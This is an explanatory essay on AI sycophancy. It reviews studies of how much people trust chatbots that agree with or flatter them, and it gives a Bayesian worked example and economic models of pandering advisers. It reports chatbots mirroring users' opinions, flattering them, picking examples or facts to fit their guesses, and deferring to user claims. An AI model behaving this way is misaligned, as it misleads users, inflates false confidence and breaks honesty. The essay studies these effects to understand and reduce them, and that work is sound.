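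How much moral trust a chatbot gained by taking the user's side depended on its style. In the published analysis, the gain was .61 points on a scale from 0 to 7, and the interaction with the friendly style was −.57. If .61 is the gain for neutral replies, the gain for friendly ones was only .04 points. The average gain across both styles was 6%, which supports this reading because .61 points would be almost 9% of even the highest possible score, so the average must have been smaller than .61.

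Sun and Wang's adaptive chatbot likewise seemed more authentic when its manner was neutral than when it was complimentary. Two experiments with different subjects suggest that people give a chatbot less credit for agreeing with them when it sounds chummy or flattering. They may suspect a friend of taking their side out of friendship, and may see the same verdict in a flat tone as a judgment based on the evidence. But friendliness had no significant effect on performance trust, and the .57 was only just significant, so the effect may be limited to how sincere the chatbot seems.

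Another source of evidence separates praise from agreement and from enthusiasm. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, had people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot's behaviour. Ratings of sycophancy fell into three groups:

- uncritical agreement, such as supporting the user's viewpoint and not questioning assumptions
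- obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery and eagerness to please
- excitement, such as enthusiasm about the conversation

In two samples of just under 300 people each, readers' trust had almost no correlation with uncritical agreement (−.01 and .02). Trust was lower when the chatbot seemed obsequious (−.26 and −.34) and higher when it seemed excited to engage (.24 and .25). Because these two parts of sycophancy were related to trust in opposite directions, overall sycophancy was almost unrelated to it (−.08 and −.11).

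These correlations don't establish the cause. A reader who distrusts a chatbot for some other reason may be quicker to call its praise excessive. The readers were also onlookers, and people who dislike seeing a stranger praised may still enjoy being praised themselves. Onlookers similarly thought less of an interviewee who mimicked a condescending interviewer. Even so, these results make it risky to attribute a sycophantic chatbot's ratings to its agreement alone, because the chatbots that agree most also tend to flatter most.

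### Being seen to change sides

A chatbot that argues against a user and gives in at the first objection is harder to take seriously than one that agrees from the start, which may simply share the user's opinion. In the three-way comparison, one participant who used the opposing chatbot called it unreliable because "it changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once." Only two people in that group made this sort of complaint.

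In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the agreeable chatbot supported the user from start to finish, and participants often described it as "objective," "fair" or "honest." In the 2025 paper, they mentioned objectivity about as often after talking to the sycophantic chatbot as after talking to the critical one. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, people also saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Users who see a chatbot's agreement as objective have no reason to trust it less for agreeing.

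Sun and Wang's chatbot opened with both sides and then dropped one, but it never had to abandon a stated opinion, and it shifted only after the user had given reasons. The man who thought he was making good points saw the shift as a sensible response to argument. Another participant thought it "totally fine" for an AI to adjust to a user with valid arguments.

A change of position can even earn trust if people see a good reason for it. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) studied a chatbot called Drew that made a factual error. In some cases Drew corrected the error, and in others a web page or another chatbot did. People who saw Drew correct itself often took this as a sign of honesty, while those in the other groups described lasting damage to their trust. However, Drew changed its answer to correct a mistake, not to agree with the user.

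None of these studies kept the chatbot's final opinion the same while varying whether users saw it change its mind, so this explanation remains largely untested. An experiment could have one chatbot agree immediately and another disagree at first and then agree. Half of the users who talked to the second chatbot would give it a good argument, and the other half would only repeat their opinion. If users lost trust only when the chatbot gave in to repetition, the problem would be changing its mind without a good reason rather than changing its mind at all.

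Cheng and colleagues suggested in 2025 that people might like sycophantic chatbots less once they could see the sycophancy. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings about sycophancy, using the same measure of trust, among others, and found that they changed how people perceived the chatbot. A label is a blunt way to make sycophancy visible, though, because users are told what to look for instead of catching the chatbot changing its answer.

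### Personal subjects

When the subject is personal, agreement can also provide comfort, which someone who has fallen out with a friend may want as much as an accurate verdict. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,075 participants and found that sycophantic AI immediately provides emotional support and boosts people's self-esteem. A user who feels better after a conversation may well call the chatbot considerate and genuine, which would raise its score for moral trust.

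Personal subjects can't be the whole explanation, because Naveed and Fain found a similar preference when people discussed plastics and working hours. A personal subject might still make the preference stronger, but nobody in these experiments compared the same chatbots on personal and impersonal subjects and measured trust in both. Comparing results across the studies doesn't help much, because when the subject was a quarrel, the alternative was also harsher and there were no correct answers to check.

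When trust is measured may matter more for personal advice than for trivia. Carro's participants could learn within minutes that the chatbot had endorsed a wrong date. The people who discussed their own conflicts rated the chatbot right after it had taken their side, before they had spoken to the other person again. If a user skipped an apology on its advice and lost a friend, they would discover the mistake only weeks later. Ibrahim and colleagues followed some users for three weeks, but to study how they approached their closest relationships. The four sets of trust experiments measured trust within a single session, so they can't show whether the trust an agreeable chatbot gains will last.

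## How much can an answer tell you if it depends on what you already think?

How much people trust an agreeable chatbot differs from how much its agreement should change their minds. In simple cases, the second can be calculated exactly using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief when new evidence comes in. The more often an assistant mirrors its user, the weaker its agreement is as evidence. Its disagreement becomes rarer but remains equally strong evidence.

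### A worked example

Suppose you think a claim is 60% likely to be true, and you tell an assistant that you lean toward believing it. With probability m, the assistant just repeats your view. Otherwise it judges for itself and is right 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false.

If the claim is true, the assistant agrees with you whenever it mirrors, which has probability m, and whenever it judges for itself and gets the answer right, which has probability 0.9(1 − m). If the claim is false, it agrees whenever it mirrors and whenever it judges for itself and gets the answer wrong, which has probability 0.1(1 − m). Dividing one total by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

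likelihood ratio of agreement = [m + 0.9(1 − m)] ÷ [m + 0.1(1 − m)]

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A belief of 60% means odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. Multiplying these by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds, and dividing the new odds by 1 plus the new odds gives the new probability. When m is 0.5, for example, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.73. The odds rise to 2.59, so the belief rises to 2.59 ÷ 3.59, or about 72%.

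| Chance of mirroring (m) | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Belief after agreement | Belief after disagreement | How often the assistant disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 9 | 93% | 14% | 42% |
| **0.5** | 1.73 | 72% | 14% | 21% |
| **0.9** | 1.09 | 62% | 14% | 4% |
| **1** | 1 | 60% | – | Never |

Even a little mirroring makes the assistant's agreement much less informative. At m = 0.1, the assistant agrees with true claims about as often as before (91% of the time instead of 90%), but it agrees with false ones nearly twice as often (19% instead of 10%). The ratio of the two rates drops from 9 to 4.8.

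Disagreement is different because the assistant can disagree only when it judges for itself. It disagrees with probability 0.1(1 − m) if the claim is true and 0.9(1 − m) if the claim is false. The (1 − m) cancels, which leaves a ratio of 1/9 for any m below 1. Your odds fall from 1.5 to about 0.17, a belief of 14%, even if the assistant mirrors nine times out of ten. However, an assistant that mirrors that often will contradict you only about once in 24 answers.

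The rarity of disagreement matters because disagreement can change your decision. If you only have to decide whether the claim is more likely true than false, you would have said "true" without asking, so agreement doesn't change your answer. You would be right 60% of the time on your own. Following the assistant raises that to 90% when m = 0, 75% when m = 0.5 and 63% when m = 0.9, and the whole improvement comes from the times it contradicts you. Agreement can matter if you need to be surer before acting. Someone who won't invest below 90% certainty could act on agreement from an assistant that never mirrors, but not from one that mirrors half the time.

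An assistant that always contradicts you has a ratio of 1, just like one that always agrees, because it disagrees whether the claim is true or false. If it contradicts you automatically only half the time and otherwise judges for itself, the earlier pattern turns around. Agreement now keeps its full force and lifts you to 93%, while disagreement lowers you only to 46%. (An assistant that always stated the opposite of its own judgment would be very informative, since you could just reverse its answers.)

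### What the example assumes

You need some estimate of m, the probability that the assistant mirrors you. Someone who mistakes a pure mirror for an independent judge will go from 60% to 93% confidence when it agrees, even though its agreement is no evidence at all. An ideal user doesn't need to know m exactly. If the assistant is equally likely to be one that always mirrors or one that never does, a single agreement should raise your belief from 60% to 72%, the same as if you knew m was 0.5. Whether real users make the right correction is an empirical question.

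In that case, the agreement also raises the chance that the assistant is the mirroring kind from 50% to 63%, because a mirror was certain to agree and an independent judge was not. A single disagreement would prove that it isn't a mirror. If it instead agrees with you about a second, unrelated claim that you also think is 60% likely, your confidence in that claim should rise only to 68%.

The example also assumes that mirroring doesn't depend on the truth. A real assistant might mirror plausible opinions more often than absurd ones. If it mirrors half the time when you are right and a fifth of the time when you are wrong, agreement is stronger evidence than the table suggests and raises your confidence to 84%. If these rates are reversed, agreement raises it to about 72%, and disagreement lowers it only to 21%.

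Finally, your reasons and the assistant's mistakes must be unrelated. If you both got the claim from the same bad article, the assistant's agreement adds very little, even if it is sincere.

### Talk that costs nothing

So far we have taken m as given. Economists who study advice ask why an adviser's answers would depart from the evidence, and what a listener who understands the adviser's motives can still learn.

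*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows more than the listener but may want something different. The adviser sends a message, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. The message affects them only through that action, so the adviser has no other reason to prefer one message to another. Later economists call such messages cheap talk.

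In a simple example, a client's ideal investment in a fund is equally likely to be any share of their savings from 0% to 100%. The adviser knows the ideal share but always wants the client to invest 10 percentage points more. If the client believed exact figures, an adviser who knew that 30% was right would say 40%. The client would expect this, so they couldn't trust an exact figure.

Vaguer advice can be credible. In a common textbook version of the model, where both sides' losses grow with the square of the distance from their ideal, the adviser can credibly report only whether the figure is below or above 30. The client then invests 15% if it is below and 65% if it is above. An adviser who knows that the figure is exactly 30 would like 40, which is 25 points from either investment, and so gains nothing by lying. If the adviser's bias is 25 points or more, the client can't believe any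 message.

Crawford and Sobel proved that the adviser in their model always, in effect, reports only a range. Under some further assumptions, the advice is more informative when the adviser's and client's preferences are closer. With full mirroring (m = 1), the adviser cares only about matching the client's opinion. It wants the same thing whatever the truth is, so its messages can't carry any information about the truth.

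But the model's adviser has a fixed bias, like a salesperson on commission, and isn't trying to please the listener. The listener also starts with no private information. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) gave the listener some private information and found that this could make the adviser's messages less informative. The adviser can't see that information, though, so it still has no opinion to mirror.

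An adviser can also slant advice while wanting nearly what the listener wants. In Che, Dessein and Kartik's *Pandering to Persuade* (2013), an adviser recommends one of several projects to someone who could also reject them all. The two have the same preferences, except that the adviser ignores the value of rejecting every project. The adviser sometimes recommends a project that looks better, even though both would be happier with another.

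### Paying people to agree

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains why an adviser would try to match the listener's opinion. It studies firms that pay workers according to a supervisor's subjective judgment of their work. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes the set-up. A boss needs to estimate some quantity, such as the best value for part of a design. A worker can learn more about it by working harder, and the boss has a rougher estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true value, the boss can judge the worker's estimate only by how close it comes to the boss's own.

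Paying a worker a bonus for coming close to the boss's estimate works as long as the worker doesn't know what the boss thinks. Both estimates tend to fall near the truth, so the worker has a good chance of matching the boss by finding the truth. But if an engineer's tests point to a 12 mm cable and the engineer has heard that the boss expects 8 mm, reporting 8 mm earns the bonus, and the boss doesn't learn what the tests showed.

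Prendergast showed that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay so that workers stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that well-designed contracts can get workers both to make the effort and to report truthfully. So the yes-man problem comes from the way the boss pays for advice, and a better payment rule can in principle remove it.

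People who rate chatbots are in a similar position to the boss. If they can't check an answer, they may score it by how well it fits what they already believe, and developers then train the model to get high scores. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) describes a long line of research that traces sycophancy to this kind of training, since answers that affirm the user get higher ratings.

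The comparison has limits. Prendergast's boss wants a good estimate and loses out when the worker conforms, whereas a user who wants comfort may get it. Overcoming Bias points out that the boss in the model should hide any opinion until the last moment, but real bosses with yes-men usually make theirs known. The post suggests that they want to show dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Neither explanation fits someone typing alone to a chatbot, who may state an opinion because people do that in conversation.

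### When agreeing looks bad

*Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) has the model closest to the worked example. A decision maker wants to know which of two equally likely states is true, and asks an adviser whose information is usually right. The adviser may be "good," with the same aims as the decision maker, or "bad," always pushing for the same decision. One of Morris's illustrations is a financial adviser who may be trying to unload surplus stock on an investor.

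If the adviser has no reason to consider the future, a good one tells the truth and a bad one always recommends the stock. The formula above then gives what the investor should believe, with even starting odds and m as the chance that the adviser is bad. As m rises, a recommendation becomes weaker evidence, but a warning remains just as strong because only a good adviser would give one.

The result changes if the investor will ask for advice again. Suppose the adviser has a 50% chance of being good, the information is right 90% of the time, and a bad adviser always recommends the stock. If a good adviser recommends the stock and it does well, the investor's belief that the adviser is good still falls from 50% to 47%, because a bad adviser was even more likely to recommend it. If the stock does badly, the belief falls to 9%. A warning against the stock raises the belief to 100%, whatever the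 stock does later.

A good adviser who wants investors to listen next time therefore has a reason to advise against a good stock. Once investors expect this, they give warnings less weight too. Morris proved that if later decisions matter enough compared with the current one, the first round of advice conveys no information, even though the good adviser and the decision maker want the same thing.

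The worked example also assumes that the assistant never disagrees just to seem independent. If it contradicted you in a quarter of the cases where it judged for itself and thought you were right, its disagreement should lower your belief only to about 35%, rather than 14%. A developer could make a chatbot's disagreement weaker evidence in the same way by training it to disagree more often without making it better at telling when users are wrong.

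Morris's result depends on everyone knowing which way a bad adviser leans. If bad advisers are equally likely to lean either way, a good adviser can tell the truth without damaging their reputation, at least when there are only two possible messages. A mirroring chatbot leans different ways with different users, but a user who has just stated an opinion knows which way it would lean with them. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, found circumstances in which concern for reputation instead pushes unbiased experts toward the stance that looks bad.

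The result also holds only if nobody can verify the adviser's evidence. If an adviser could later prove what they had seen, concern for reputation would keep them honest. Chatbots can often give evidence along with their verdicts, so the likelihood ratio of the verdict doesn't measure everything a listener can learn from the answer.

### Facts that come with the verdict

A chatbot that was always going to say yes may still mention a tax rule you had never heard of. You can look the rule up, and whether it is true doesn't depend on why the chatbot mentioned it.

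In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) provide the best evidence that this matters in practice. They gave 1,500 people decisions from 30 kinds of task, such as dividing up a portfolio or forecasting the stock market. People said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before making it. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet talking to it brought the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer.

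The chatbot brought people's choices closer together, although most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected it to push people further apart. It gave 63% more arguments in favour than against, but nearly four in ten were still against, and some of those were probably new to the person reading them. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, this moderating effect shrank, and choices ended up about as far apart as with no chatbot.

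True facts can also mislead if someone has selected them. Suppose five facts bear on a claim, and each has a 60% chance of favouring the claim if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false. If you pick one at random and it favours the claim, that result is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true, and your belief should rise from 60% to 69%. But an assistant that searches all five for a favourable fact will find one 99% of the time if the claim is true and 92% of the time if it is false. Even if it shows you the same fact you would have picked, the ratio is only 1.07, and your belief should rise only to 62%.

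Selection matters much less for a fact that would be very unlikely if the claim were false. If you think a company has filed for bankruptcy and the assistant finds the court filing, it doesn't matter how hard the assistant was trying to please you.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyzed what happens when an assistant produces examples to fit the user's hypothesis. Averaged over users whose hypotheses reflect their initial beliefs, belief in each hypothesis does not change. But each user who mistakes the examples for a fair sample becomes more confident in their own hypothesis. A user who knew how the assistant chose the examples would learn nothing from them, because they depend on the user's hypothesis and not on the truth.

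In one experiment, 557 people tried to work out a rule for sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers had to be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by 2." A chatbot gave them more sets. When the sets were random even numbers, 29.5% of people found the rule, compared with 14.1% when the sets were chosen to break the person's guess, 8.4% when they were chosen to fit it, and 5.9% with an ordinary chatbot. Deliberately opposing people seems to have helped less than ignoring what they thought.

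The two experiments are compatible. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants faced decisions on which a chatbot has plenty of general knowledge to offer, while the number puzzle provided almost no information beyond the examples. A chatbot's facts are most likely to make up for a verdict that mirrors your view when you can check them elsewhere and when some of them count against that view.

Over a long conversation, even accurate facts and a warning may not be enough to protect a user from false beliefs. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a perfectly rational user talking to a sycophantic chatbot. The user could become dangerously confident in an outlandish belief, even when the chatbot never made false claims, and also when the user knew it might be sycophantic. This is possible because a rational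 user's beliefs are right on average, so some users can still end up very wrong.

### Copied style and hidden opinions

These figures don't change if the assistant copies your style. Suppose you write casually, so the assistant puts "lol" in 80% of its replies regardless of its verdict. The 0.8 then appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the likelihood ratio and cancels. The exception is wording that signals confidence, such as a "definitely" copied from you.

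Keeping your opinion to yourself is like Prendergast's boss hiding an estimate. With no opinion to repeat, an assistant that would otherwise mirror you may judge for itself, and its agreement then has a ratio of 9 again. But it could also guess what you want to hear. If it does that half the time, and its guesses are no better than coin flips, agreement raises your confidence to 78%, still above the 72% you would get from an assistant that knew your view and repeated it half the time. Disagreement becomes weaker evidence, however, and lowers your confidence only to 39%.

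Hiding an opinion is harder than it sounds. Batista and Griffiths give the example of asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer, "or is it just me?" The chatbot is likely to say yes, even if you ask whether they are getting shorter instead.

### Mirroring or learning from the user?

Your opinion may be evidence, which a good judge would take into account, so an assistant that moves toward your view isn't necessarily mirroring you.

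How far an assistant should move toward your view depends on how reliable you are. Say its own evidence puts a claim at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and you tell it that you believe the claim. If people like you are right about such claims 60% of the time, your opinion multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the assistant should move to 14%, which is also where you should end up after an honest disagreement. Saying "you're right" would then be sycophantic. But if you are a specialist who is right about such claims 95% of the time, your opinion multiplies the odds by 19, so the assistant should move to 68% and would be correct to say "you're right".

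You then have to be careful not to count your own evidence twice. In the worked example, an assistant that combined its favourable judgment with your 60% would report 93%. That figure already includes your opinion, so you should adopt it as it is. If you combined it with your 60% again, as if it were independent, you would get 95%.

*Pander Score* (2026) uses this distinction to define pandering as support for a factual claim that follows the user's apparent stance beyond what any new evidence from the user justifies. It is difficult to measure how much movement the evidence justifies. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) does this by asking a model for a probability three times: with no opinion in the question, with an unnamed third party's opinion, and with the same opinion from the user. If a model gave 30%, 40% and 55%, the first 10 points could be a response to the opinion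 as evidence, and the other 15 would be extra deference to the user.

This control is useful but imperfect. A user may know more than an unnamed stranger, for instance about their own symptoms, so giving the user's view some extra weight can be justified. A model can also reach the right answer by the wrong process. Atwell and colleagues note that sycophancy sometimes reduces error in models that otherwise respond too weakly to evidence, because the user's influence happens to compensate for the weak response.

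Shapira and colleagues think that much of what researchers call sycophancy is ordinary updating that gives the user's word too much weight. They took multiple-choice questions that four recent models had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and far more often still when it came from an apparently credible source. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference, which suggests that the models weren't just saying what the user wanted to hear.

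The same work shows why a low rate of agreement is not enough to make an assistant informative. On a set of questions where the suggested answer was right half the time, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 deferred too readily to users, while Opus 5 barely distinguished between users and trustworthy sources. Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy made models less willing to follow users but also less willing to follow reliable sources, and the two effects were closely related in size.

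## Do people discount agreement from a source that would have agreed anyway?

People usually discount such agreement when they know what the speaker stood to gain and the speaker is pleasing somebody else. They are much worse at discounting agreement with their own opinions, and explaining where the agreement came from doesn't always help. This is a problem for chatbot users, who mostly get agreement with their own opinions and no explanation.

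Discounting agreement means letting it raise your confidence less because the source had another reason to agree. In the earlier worked example, an assistant that mirrors half the time agrees with someone who is 60% confident. If they discounted the agreement correctly, their confidence would rise to 72% rather than 93%.

### One speech, two audiences

*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes an experiment, published the same year by Eagly, Wood and Chaiken, on how people judge a politician who may be saying what a crowd wants to hear. Participants read about a small western town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. The researchers described the dispute so that readers started out neutral.

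Readers then saw part of a campaign speech by a lawyer running for mayor. The speech always took the environmental side, but the researchers varied what readers knew about him. Some learned that he had past ties to industry or to environmental interests. Some learned that his audience was either company workers or a mixture of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

When the lawyer told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, readers attributed his position to the audience. They thought he was insincere and found him less persuasive than when he said the same words to company workers. A lawyer with an environmental past also persuaded readers less than one with an industrial past, but they thought he believed what he said and had a slanted view of the facts.

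Wood calls a slant in the speaker's own view a knowledge bias, and the tailoring of speech to an audience a reporting bias. A chatbot whose training data makes it lean the same way on nuclear power with everyone has something like a knowledge bias. One that mirrors its users has something closer to a reporting bias, which Wood says can be caused by extreme politeness, for example.

Wood reads nine earlier experiments as fitting the same pattern. In them, speakers who went against expectation generally seemed more honest, sincere, expert and impartial, and they changed more minds. Mills and Jellison (1967) varied whether a speech had supposedly been given to an audience that would welcome it. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) studied people who argue against their own interests. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* describes their speaker as a criminal calling for stronger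 law enforcement. Wood adds that few of the researchers behind the nine experiments checked what their readers had expected the speaker to say, and that the predicted effect didn't always appear.

### A penalty or a bonus?

Comparing an expected speech with an unexpected one can't show whether readers are discounting the first or giving extra credit to the second. Suppose readers rate the lawyer's case 5 out of 10 when he speaks to environmentalists and 7 when he speaks to company workers. If they would have given 7 to a speaker with no known motive, they are discounting the expected speech. If they would have given 5, they are only giving extra credit to the unexpected one.

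Experiments that added a neutral speaker have had conflicting results. In a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano, as reported by Wood, a speaker who said the expected thing lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as one about whom readers had no expectations. A later experiment on "reluctant testimony", or evidence against the witness's own interests, compared biased, reluctant and objective sources. The biased sources persuaded people least, and the other two did not differ significantly.

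The later result matches the Bayesian calculation, since mirroring makes agreement weaker evidence without making disagreement stronger evidence. The older result does not necessarily contradict this, because readers who know nothing about a speaker may already suspect some bias and so partly discount the "neutral" speaker too.

### Liking the audience

Readers don't seem to think less of a speaker for liking his audience. In *Effect on opinion change of the communicator's liking for the audience* (1971), Mills gave 128 college women a speech in favour of a broad, general education, which a visiting writer had supposedly delivered to business or engineering students. Half of the women read that he had always admired the students he was addressing and had never cared for the other group. The other half read the reverse.

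On a scale from −30 to +30, agreement with the speech averaged 9.4 when the writer liked his audience and about 6.2 when he didn't. The difference is roughly a third of a standard deviation and only just reached statistical significance (F = 3.94, when about 3.92 was needed). It isn't clear why the liking helped. Mills had assumed that a speaker who likes his listeners seems more sincere to outsiders, but the women's ratings of his sincerity didn't differ. In a related 1968 experiment, Mills and Jellison had found that readers agreed more with a musician who had spoken to music students, or an engineer who had spoken to engineering students, than with either one speaking to the other's audience.

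Nothing in Mills's account suggested that business students wanted to hear about general education, so the writer's affection gave readers no reason to think he had changed his message. In the mayoral race, the audience did want to hear the message. If this carries over to chatbots, people shouldn't discount a reply because the chatbot is warm or resembles them, but they might discount it for agreeing with them if they see a motive for the agreement.

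But the readers in these experiments were observers. Eagly and colleagues' readers began with no opinion on the river, and in the experiment Wood designed for the thesis, the speaker always opposed the reader's side in a dispute about pornography on campus. The experiments therefore show that people recognize when a speaker is pandering to others. They provide little evidence about how people respond when a speaker repeats their own opinion back to them, which is the usual case with a chatbot.

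### Advisers chosen because they agree with you

*Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009) comes much closer to that case. *Echo Chamber Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes the method. Participants estimated the calories in various foods and said how confident they were. They then saw three advisers' estimates and could revise their own. They earned a bonus for accurate answers and also bet on their final estimates.

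On half of the trials, a heading described the three estimates as random draws from a pool of 100 earlier participants' answers. On the other half, it described them as "selected from those closest to your own initial opinion". Unlike this second heading, a mirroring source doesn't disclose that its opinions were chosen to match the listener's.

Suppose you guess 300 calories and the truth is 450. Three random estimates might be 250, 420 and 600. They disagree with each other, which is unsettling, but averaging all four numbers gives about 393, much closer to the truth. The three closest estimates out of 100 might be 290, 300 and 310. You would have found three close neighbours for almost any sensible guess, so they tell you hardly anything, and the average leaves you at 300. (They aren't completely useless. If you guessed 3,000 and the nearest answer was 900, you would know that something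 was wrong.)

Yaniv and colleagues found that participants were more accurate after seeing the random estimates but more confident after seeing the ones that resembled their own. The researchers suggest that people undervalue independent opinions when these seem to conflict, and place some trust in agreement even when it comes from how someone picked the sample.

Related experiments on news sources support the same conclusion. In one set, people were equally confident in a conclusion whether several sources had reached it separately or had all taken it from a single original. This happened even when they had just said that separate sources were more believable.

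People discount repeated agreement more when the dependence between sources is very obvious. Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"* describes follow-up studies by Connor Desai and colleagues, which used tweets about polls. When the relationship between the sources was unambiguous, separate sources convinced people more than repetition of one source did, but people still gave the repetition some weight. Connor Desai suggests that repetition may make a claim familiar, and that familiarity alone may raise confidence.

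Either of two differences could explain why readers saw through the lawyer but Yaniv's participants didn't see through the calorie estimates. First, every calorie adviser was honest, and the bias came entirely from the selection of estimates. Asking "does this person mean it?" worked well on a politician, but it wouldn't have helped participants detect that bias. Second, the estimates supported the participants' own guesses, while the lawyer was pleasing strangers. Both differences are unfavourable to chatbot users, because a chatbot can mislead by choosing which true things to mention, and it usually chooses them to suit the reader.

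### A chatbot that picks examples to fit your theory

Batista and Griffiths built their model of sycophancy around this kind of selection, with a chatbot that makes up examples to fit the user's hypothesis. After each example, a rational user multiplies their belief in each hypothesis by how probable that hypothesis makes the example:

new belief in a hypothesis ∝ old belief × probability of the example if the hypothesis is true

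If the examples come from the real process, this rule favours the hypothesis that best matches reality over many rounds. A user who unknowingly applies it to examples from a sycophantic chatbot counts their own guess as evidence that the guess is right.

In an invented example, a user has seen the numbers 2-4-6 and gives an 80% chance to the rule "even numbers going up by 2" and a 20% chance to the true rule, "any even numbers". If one in ten random sets of even numbers goes up by 2, a chatbot that ignores the user's guess will show a set that breaks the narrower rule nine times out of ten, and the user will then drop that rule.

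Suppose 100 such users have a sycophantic chatbot, and 80 name the narrow rule while 20 name the broad one. All 80 get a set that goes up by 2, and so do 2 of the other 20. Those 82 people become about 98% sure of the narrow rule. The remaining 18 see a set that breaks the narrow rule and give it up. The average belief in the narrow rule is still 80% (0.82 × 0.976), so as a group they have learned nothing, but most of them are now nearly certain of something false.

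These users' only mistake is to assume that the chatbot would have shown them the same examples whatever they had guessed. None of them is vain or looking for flattery. A user who knew that the examples depended on the guess would discount them completely and stay at 80%.

In their experiment with the even-number puzzle, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Batista and Griffiths also measured people's confidence. In each of three rounds, people stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The last column of the table gives the average change in confidence from the first round to the third.

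| How the chatbot chose the next numbers | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **At random from even numbers** | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| **To break the person's guess** | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| **No instruction, but told to praise and validate** | 11.8% | Below +9.5 |
| **To fit the person's guess** | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| **Ordinary chatbot** | 5.9% | +5.4 |

As with the calories, the people who did best were the least confident. Confidence fell by more than half the scale among those who saw random numbers, which was the right reaction for most of them, since about 70% still had the wrong rule. Among people who failed to find the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points if the numbers fitted their guess and fell by 15.8 points if the numbers contradicted it.

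Praise seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples. The chatbot told to make people feel intelligent and correct raised their confidence less, if at all, than the one that picked fitting numbers. A user on guard against flattery may therefore overlook how the examples were chosen.

Some of the differences in the table are less certain than they look. The difference in discovery rates between fitting the person's guess (8.4%) and breaking it (14.1%) wasn't significant. Batista and Griffiths report that the ordinary chatbot was statistically equivalent to the one that deliberately fitted people's guesses, but for discovery they counted any gap within 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, which is a wide margin when the ordinary chatbot's rate was only 5.9%. The similar increases in confidence (+5.4 and +9.5) are better evidence that the two chatbots worked alike.

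More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The random numbers may have frustrated them. If a similar share of the random group also left without giving a final rule, and none of them would have found it, the group's discovery rate would fall from 29.5% to about 25%, still more than four times the ordinary chatbot's rate.

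Participants weren't told how the chatbot chose its numbers, so it would be unfair to say they failed to discount its agreement. The ordinary chatbot's choices may not have come from a tendency to please users. Batista and Griffiths point out that a model may interpret a stated hypothesis as a request for examples that illustrate it. People working on the puzzle alone also mostly test sets of numbers that fit their own theory. Reasonable behavior by both the user and the chatbot can therefore leave the user overconfident.

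### Opinions, emails and technical problems

People have more reason to defend their political opinions than their answers to number puzzles. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje and colleagues had people hold short conversations about politics with chatbots. According to Batista and Griffiths's summary of the results, talking to a sycophantic chatbot left people with more extreme attitudes and more certainty. They also rated themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic, and more often rated themselves "better than average".

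People may have become more certain because the chatbot gave them good arguments they hadn't heard, so their certainty doesn't prove that they took its agreement at face value. The change in their self-ratings is harder to explain this way. Discussing politics with a chatbot for a few minutes gives people almost no evidence of how empathetic they are, apart from the chatbot's approval. If they had discounted that approval, their self-ratings should hardly have changed.

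Naveed and Fain found a less pronounced result in their policy conversations. The chatbots didn't differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions, but people who talked to the objective version were more likely to lose confidence than people who talked to the default one. So disagreement had some effect, even though people liked and trusted its source less.

In a separate study, 198 people drafted two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and asked a chatbot for feedback at least twice before revising them. People lengthened their drafts more after feedback from the objective chatbot than from the mildly sycophantic one, which suggests that some took gentle feedback to mean their drafts needed little work. But the final emails didn't differ significantly in quality, which may be because a task like complaining about headphones is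 too easy for flattery to do much harm.

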